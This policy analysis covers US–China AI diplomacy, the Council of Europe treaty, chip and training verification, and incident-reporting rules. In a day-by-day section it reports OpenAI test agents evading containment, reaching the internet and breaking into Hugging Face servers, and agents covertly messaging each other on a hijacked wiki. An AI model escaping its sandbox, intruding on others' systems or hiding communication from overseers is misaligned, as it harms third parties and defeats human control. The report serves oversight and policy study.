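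### Washington, September 2026

The Washington meeting took place on 24 September as planned. Most of the preparation on AI happened the weekend before, during trade talks that included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for incidents. American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

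On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he wrote that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Besides what to call AI, the United States and China agreed on two things. They set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety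 channel* (2026).

The channel could be valuable because the victim of an attack by an AI agent cannot easily tell whether anyone ordered it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese electricity company's systems instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the US government and retaliated. A quick message from Washington could then have explained what had happened and how to block the agent.

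But Washington would have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, and perhaps reveal a weakness in American systems too. An official under pressure could easily decide that a case was not serious enough to report. The two governments therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, but their September announcement did not define one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also found it unclear what each side would tell the other.

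### Shenzhen, November 2026

At a dinner in New York in November, Bessent said he still hoped to build the channel with China for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). A week later, two days before Trump and Xi met again, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

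Three accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on what it achieved:

- Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported.
- Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
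- In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions.

The military understanding would go further than the Lima statement, since it covers more than nuclear weapons. However, Bessent's version applies only to "major" actions, which might leave out a single drone strike or the hacking of a power station. It is also unclear whether a commander must approve every target or could approve an operation once and let software choose the targets for a week. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

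Each country could make it more definite through its own military rules. In a June memorandum, Trump ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. According to Tanner and colleagues, the memorandum also required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An American developer that insisted on human control in its contracts could therefore lose them, so the safeguard would have to come from the government.

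According to The Korea Times, the exchange promised for November was probably the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the two governments kept to their timetable, but the exchange was only a conversation and, by Trump's account, they did not define the main term. Asia-Pacific governments meeting in the same city reached a consensus on the safe use of AI, according to the Chinese official who chaired their talks (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*).

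### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Asia Times (2026) reported that 28 countries, mainly developing ones, formed AI partnerships with China there. The 29 signatories are probably those 28 countries plus China.

At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems. Members can therefore probably expect practical help using AI, much of it based on Chinese models and equipment. This is attractive to governments that cannot afford their own data centres, and it helps Chinese companies find customers.

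Safety is a small part of these plans. "Security governance" is one of the action plan's eight areas, but the outcomes Tanner and colleagues list include no joint tests of frontier models and no limits on them. The organisation is new and could later spread a common set of tests among its members. Whether that helped would depend on the tests and on whether members could question the results for Chinese models.

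### The American-led Pax Silica

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, a supply-chain group whose declaration is non-binding. Ten of its 24 signatories joined at its second summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Netherlands is especially important because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of using AI for growth. The group issued another declaration in November, though reports differ on how many countries signed it.

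To help members with trade, the State Department plans three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, for a system that records where shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. The first trial will be at Panama's ports.

Pax Silica does no direct safety work, since none of the outcomes reported from its June summit concerns testing models. The United States and its partners want reliable records of where chips go for commercial and security reasons, but those records would also help anyone who later had to check a limit on computing power. China would not trust a system that only its rivals ran, though the engineering behind it would still be useful.

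A country might reasonably want what both groups offer, and neither group's founding aims require members to do anything about severe risks. The danger is that each group adopts its own technical rules, which a later agreement between them would have to reconcile.

### What American partners can rely on

The US government supports voluntary cooperation but opposes any international body with authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed the dialogue with China on condition that it did not "drift toward global governance". Stan reported that the administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

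The administration has largely taken the same approach at home, as in its June 2026 executive order on voluntary early access to models. Officials use a classified process to choose which models the order covers. The order also set up a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate fixing software vulnerabilities. Bessent's department therefore has some responsibility for AI security as well as trade, which makes him a less surprising choice to negotiate the incident channel.

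The approach to exports was much less voluntary. In June, for example, the administration forced Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5, offline. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in a separate Brookings article that the embargo had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

Kerry's argument is persuasive. A foreign hospital could lose an American model overnight, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight Chinese model the hospital has already downloaded. A government might therefore prefer the Chinese model even if it has weaker safeguards. The hold may have had a good security reason, but partners could not judge this without seeing the evidence.

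The administration's agreement with developers also does not include US partners. Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, five days after his meeting with Xi. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

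The accord sets dates and includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call. Outside auditors could also reduce the problem of companies assessing their own work. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire the auditors, so it is not yet clear what standards the auditors will apply. Other governments would benefit if the auditors' findings became public, because otherwise they will have to rely on the US government's account.

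### What rivals can safely share

Sharing safety research is difficult because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly as a safety technique, but it later became one of the main ways of turning a language model into a useful product. If the United States had shared the technique with China as a safety measure, it would also have helped China's chatbot industry.

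*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable: shared protocols for handling models safely, and research on ways to verify agreements.

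American and Chinese laboratories could agree on how to isolate a model during a dangerous test, without showing each other the model, and on what an incident report should contain. Neither step would improve a competing product, and each country benefits if the other's laboratories have fewer accidents.

Joint testing needs more care, because test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous and a rival can learn from the results how advanced a model is. The countries could still share general methods, such as how to report uncertainty or how many attempts to allow. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing standards could require sharing no more than this. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, but American and Chinese testers could begin with the network's public guidance.

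A protocol for protecting model weights may be harmless to share as a list of principles but revealing once engineers explain which defences they use. Bucknall and colleagues' approach is therefore more useful for judging a particular project than for approving a whole subject in advance.

### Talks without governments

Scientists from both countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

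In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself
- deceiving its developers about whether it would cross the other lines

Two months later, ministers in Seoul described several of the same dangers. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, but the ideas were already common among researchers. China did not sign the Seoul text, so Chinese scientists had publicly accepted stricter language than their government would.

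At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants went on to discuss how governments might prepare for emergencies and make red lines verifiable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by researchers from China, the United States and several other countries, also lists work that competitors could usefully share. It compares such sharing to rival aircraft makers cooperating on aviation safety.

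Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a separate private dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Former officials in such talks can try out ideas that a serving official could not raise without appearing to make an offer. These discussions may have helped prepare the Lima statement, though this is hard to prove. But no participant can commit a government or a company, and participants who already worry about AI may agree more easily than the officials they hope to persuade.

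### Does rivalry rule out cooperation?

There is good evidence for pessimism. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each government sees the other as the problem. If both believe the leader in AI will gain a lasting military advantage, neither will want to slow down.

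Enemies can cooperate when an accident would hurt both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. In 1972 their navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea. American officials had also told Soviet officials about coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapons more powerful. In 1987 the two countries went much further and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory.

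These examples give more reason to expect agreement on warnings and accident prevention than on limits to AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI software is easy to copy and has many civilian uses. The major nuclear limits also came when the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly comparable. China has refused to join nuclear limits with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, and it could object to a cap on AI development for a similar reason. A freeze would preserve the large American lead in computing power, while Washington would find it hard to accept a limit that let China catch up.

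A channel can also go unused. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel will need staff with instructions to answer during a political dispute, when it will matter most.

The closest precedent is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. American and Chinese officials have not yet publicly named the AI events that would require such a message. A first agreement could cover just one, an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and enters computers in the other country. Trump and Xi could agree on that when they meet in Miami in mid-December, without settling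 anything about chips.

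## Where does cooperation remain thin?

Cooperation is thinnest where a government would have to limit its own developers or let foreigners check on them. The only binding international treaty on AI is not yet in force, governments have not agreed on a level of danger at which developers must stop, and no country inspects another's AI data centres. Cooperation on incident reporting is also weak, which is more surprising because almost everyone involved says they want it. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the main reporting rules for AI were European and Californian, and it was unclear whether they covered the model that did most of the damage.

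### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories in June 2026, after Albania signed, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and by late October only the EU had done so, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the signatories are Council members,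 so the target is within reach. China and India have not signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify.

The convention's duties are firmest for public authorities. For private companies, each government chooses whether to apply its obligations or take other suitable measures. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised other measures. A developer could therefore face quite different rules in these three jurisdictions even if all of them ratified.

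The text also contains large exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It excludes research on systems not yet available outside the developer, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions probably led more governments to sign, but they exclude much of what worries specialists about frontier AI.

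### Red lines that nobody has turned into rules

More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. They warned that AI may become increasingly difficult to control, and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things it must never do. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any.

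Governments can fairly easily agree on the general idea of a red line. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, and few governments would argue otherwise. To make this a rule, governments would have to decide what counts as serious, who judges whether a model has done it, and what the developer must do next.

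OpenAI's models arguably crossed that line in July 2026. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI itself decided to shut down the research model mainly responsible, pause some other work and delay a release. These were serious steps, but another company could have carried on without breaking any international agreement.

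Technical and political obstacles have kept governments from agreeing on a common limit. Companies define dangerous abilities differently, and testers have no agreed scores for the most serious ones. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Any strict limit would also mainly affect American and Chinese developers, whose governments are competing with each other.

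A limit based on events might be easier to agree on than one based on test scores. For example, if a model entered outside computers without permission, governments could require its developer to stop using it until independent experts had investigated. Governments would still argue about borderline cases, but they would not first have to predict how dangerous a model was.

### How inspectors could check chips and training

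An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors to find the chips, identify the data centres that house them, and check what companies do there. Large data centres are the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 leading chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so satellite images and power records can reveal it, though they cannot show what the chips are computing.

No international agreement requires a system for checking where AI chips are, although engineers could build one with existing technology. Inspectors could measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres from the computer. The chip's owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot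 appear close. The chip also needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy to another machine. Older chips may not be secure enough for such a system.

Checking a training run is harder. A company could save copies of its model at regular intervals, with a record of the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training and see whether they got the same results. If the company had falsified 5% of the record, a single check would have a 5% chance of finding a false part, but 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

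Inspectors could check a company's training records by repeating the training, but this works only if the company has recorded every run, so they would also have to account for its chips. Because the records contain valuable secrets, inspectors would need to repeat the training on computers that both sides trusted. Small differences between machines can change the result slightly, and inspectors would have to tell those changes apart from cheating. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem, but rival governments have no complete system ready to use.

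These methods would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's models escaped during ordinary internal testing, which a limit on large training runs would not have prohibited. Inspectors would have had to examine the barriers around the test, which is more like checking a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses than counting missiles.

### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The dates below come from Axios, OpenAI's technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

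| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents; staff on duty let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents get around the controls and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it, and says it has told the police |
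| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI did not understand what had happened until a week after the break-in ended, though it then acted quickly. In the meantime, Hugging Face was investigating an attacker it could not identify. According to OpenAI (2026), the company later brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. This outside check was useful, but OpenAI arranged it. Governments have no AI equivalent of the international rules that determine which country investigates when an airliner crashes abroad and which others may take part.

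#### Who had to be told, and how fast

Both companies are American, but OpenAI sells its models in Europe, so EU law matters too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the main duty, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines in days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Brookings is the source for the Californian deadlines, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office is the source for the proposed federal law. The dates in the last column are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack.

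| Rule | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Latest date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Five days for a cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 25 July, as a cybersecurity breach |
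| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 4 August, if the law covers the breach |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | The US Commerce Department | Seven days | None, as it is not law |

OpenAI did inform the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's rules covered this breach but may not cover future ones. The rules probably applied here because GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, even though the damage would have been much the same.

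California's law may not have applied either. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and this incident caused neither. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over both conditions.

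The AI Office has since begun investigating. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had entered three outside organisations' systems, voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the investigation as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

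#### Cases with no clear deadline

OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The company has filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so The Next Web argues that neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

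In another case, involving the software service RubyGems, the Commission said OpenAI had been in contact but had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says its industry also has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

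The gap in reporting is even larger for warning signs. If a rule had required a report of the 27 June alert within five days, a regulator would have known about it by 2 July, nine days before the break-in began. The regulator might not have understood the alert any better than OpenAI's staff did, and a rule this broad would produce many false alarms. But a regulator that received similar reports from several companies could notice a pattern that none of the companies could see alone. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

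None of these rules ensures that a warning reaches the other countries at risk. California's statute, as published on CounselStack, lets the state pass reports to state bodies and the federal government, but its passage on sharing does not mention foreign governments. The statute also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The European Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework, which would make reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to send them to other countries.

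### No tested plan for an emergency

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not said publicly what would trigger a message. According to ITU, American and Chinese experts have used simulations and tabletop exercises (discussions of an imaginary crisis) in their unofficial talks. Such exercises help people find problems before a real emergency, but no government has announced a joint exercise for a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

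The attack on Hugging Face revealed a practical problem that such an exercise could have found. When the company's staff tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. OpenAI later gave them special access to its models. Governments and developers could arrange such access in advance for hospitals, power companies and national computer security teams, including those in countries where no frontier developer is based.

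Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted an early-warning convention that requires states to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had agreed on nothing comparable for AI. The attack did far less harm than Chernobyl, so governments were under less pressure to act, but it would be better to reach an agreement before a disaster happens.

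### Unreleased models and open ones

No international agreement requires developers to tell any government about the existence of AI models they use internally. California does require large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions, according to UN Today. This was more careful than a public release and gave some defenders time to repair their systems, but a private company decided which defenders went first. A water company in a country without access may run the same vulnerable software and learn of the flaw much later.

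Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, partly because AI is speeding up the development of better AI. A watchdog would be most useful if it could examine models before release. But developers would then have to share some of their most valuable secrets with it, and governments might not want foreign inspectors to see what their security agencies use.

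Governments also have no common rule on which tests a developer should complete before publishing a model's weights. Hugging Face's experience is a good argument against a general ban on publishing weights, since the company got help from an open model that it could not get from commercial ones. A more modest agreement could require testing and advance notice for models near the frontier, when a delay can still make a difference.

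### Military AI

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They had discussed them for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

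The decision is progress, but the rules will cover only part of military AI. An army can also use a frontier model to analyse intelligence, plan an operation or attack a computer network. The UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to study military uses, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. The people who discuss loss of control therefore often work separately from those who negotiate over weapons, though both groups may be worried about the same model.

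Governments have strong reasons to keep military software secret, and an agreement on its use would be especially difficult to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change one into the other with a software update. An agreement could still require armed forces to record who approved each attack, which would help investigators afterwards if the government let them see the records.

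### Countries that cannot test a model

The international network of AI safety institutes has nine countries and the EU as members. If all 27 EU states are counted, 158 of the UN's 193 members are outside it. China and a few others have their own testers, but many do not.

Even the EU has limited capacity. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe, and they serve 27 countries. The EU also has a panel of outside scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. A small country could hardly afford either. Developers also have little reason to offer early access to a government whose citizens are a tiny part of their market.

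Test results for biological or hacking risks apply almost everywhere, so one capable institute could share them with many governments and spare each country from repeating the tests. Local testers are more useful for checking whether safeguards work in their own language, or whether a model gives safe advice to the country's nurses. A regional centre could do some of this local testing for several countries, but no forum has yet promised lasting funds for a network of such centres.

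### Is it reasonable to wait for better science?

Those who favour caution can point to several rules and tests that came too early. In November 2024, three institutes published different scores for the same model. In February 2026, members of their network still disagreed about whether every evaluation needs an account of how the ability being tested could cause harm. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months that summer, which suggests that lawmakers had set dates before everyone was ready. A treaty with the wrong threshold could be much harder to correct than a European law, because every party might have to agree to the change.

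Good evidence also supports the view that diplomacy is too slow. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, and by mid-July agents had broken into another company's systems. The Council of Europe's AI convention was open for signature for 20 months before anyone ratified it. The experts on autonomous weapons have until late 2028 to write a text, and several generations of models will probably appear before then.

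Governments can set up emergency contacts and incident reporting without settled science, which a common limit on what models may do would require. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the main facts of the July breach within about ten days without having to resolve disagreements about the likelihood of human extinction. Governments could have shared those facts quickly if they had agreed beforehand on whom to tell.

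Waiting could also weaken a later agreement, since verification methods take years to develop. In 1958, American, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Five years later their governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. If governments do not develop ways to check AI training now, they may later be able to agree only on limits to whatever is easiest to see.
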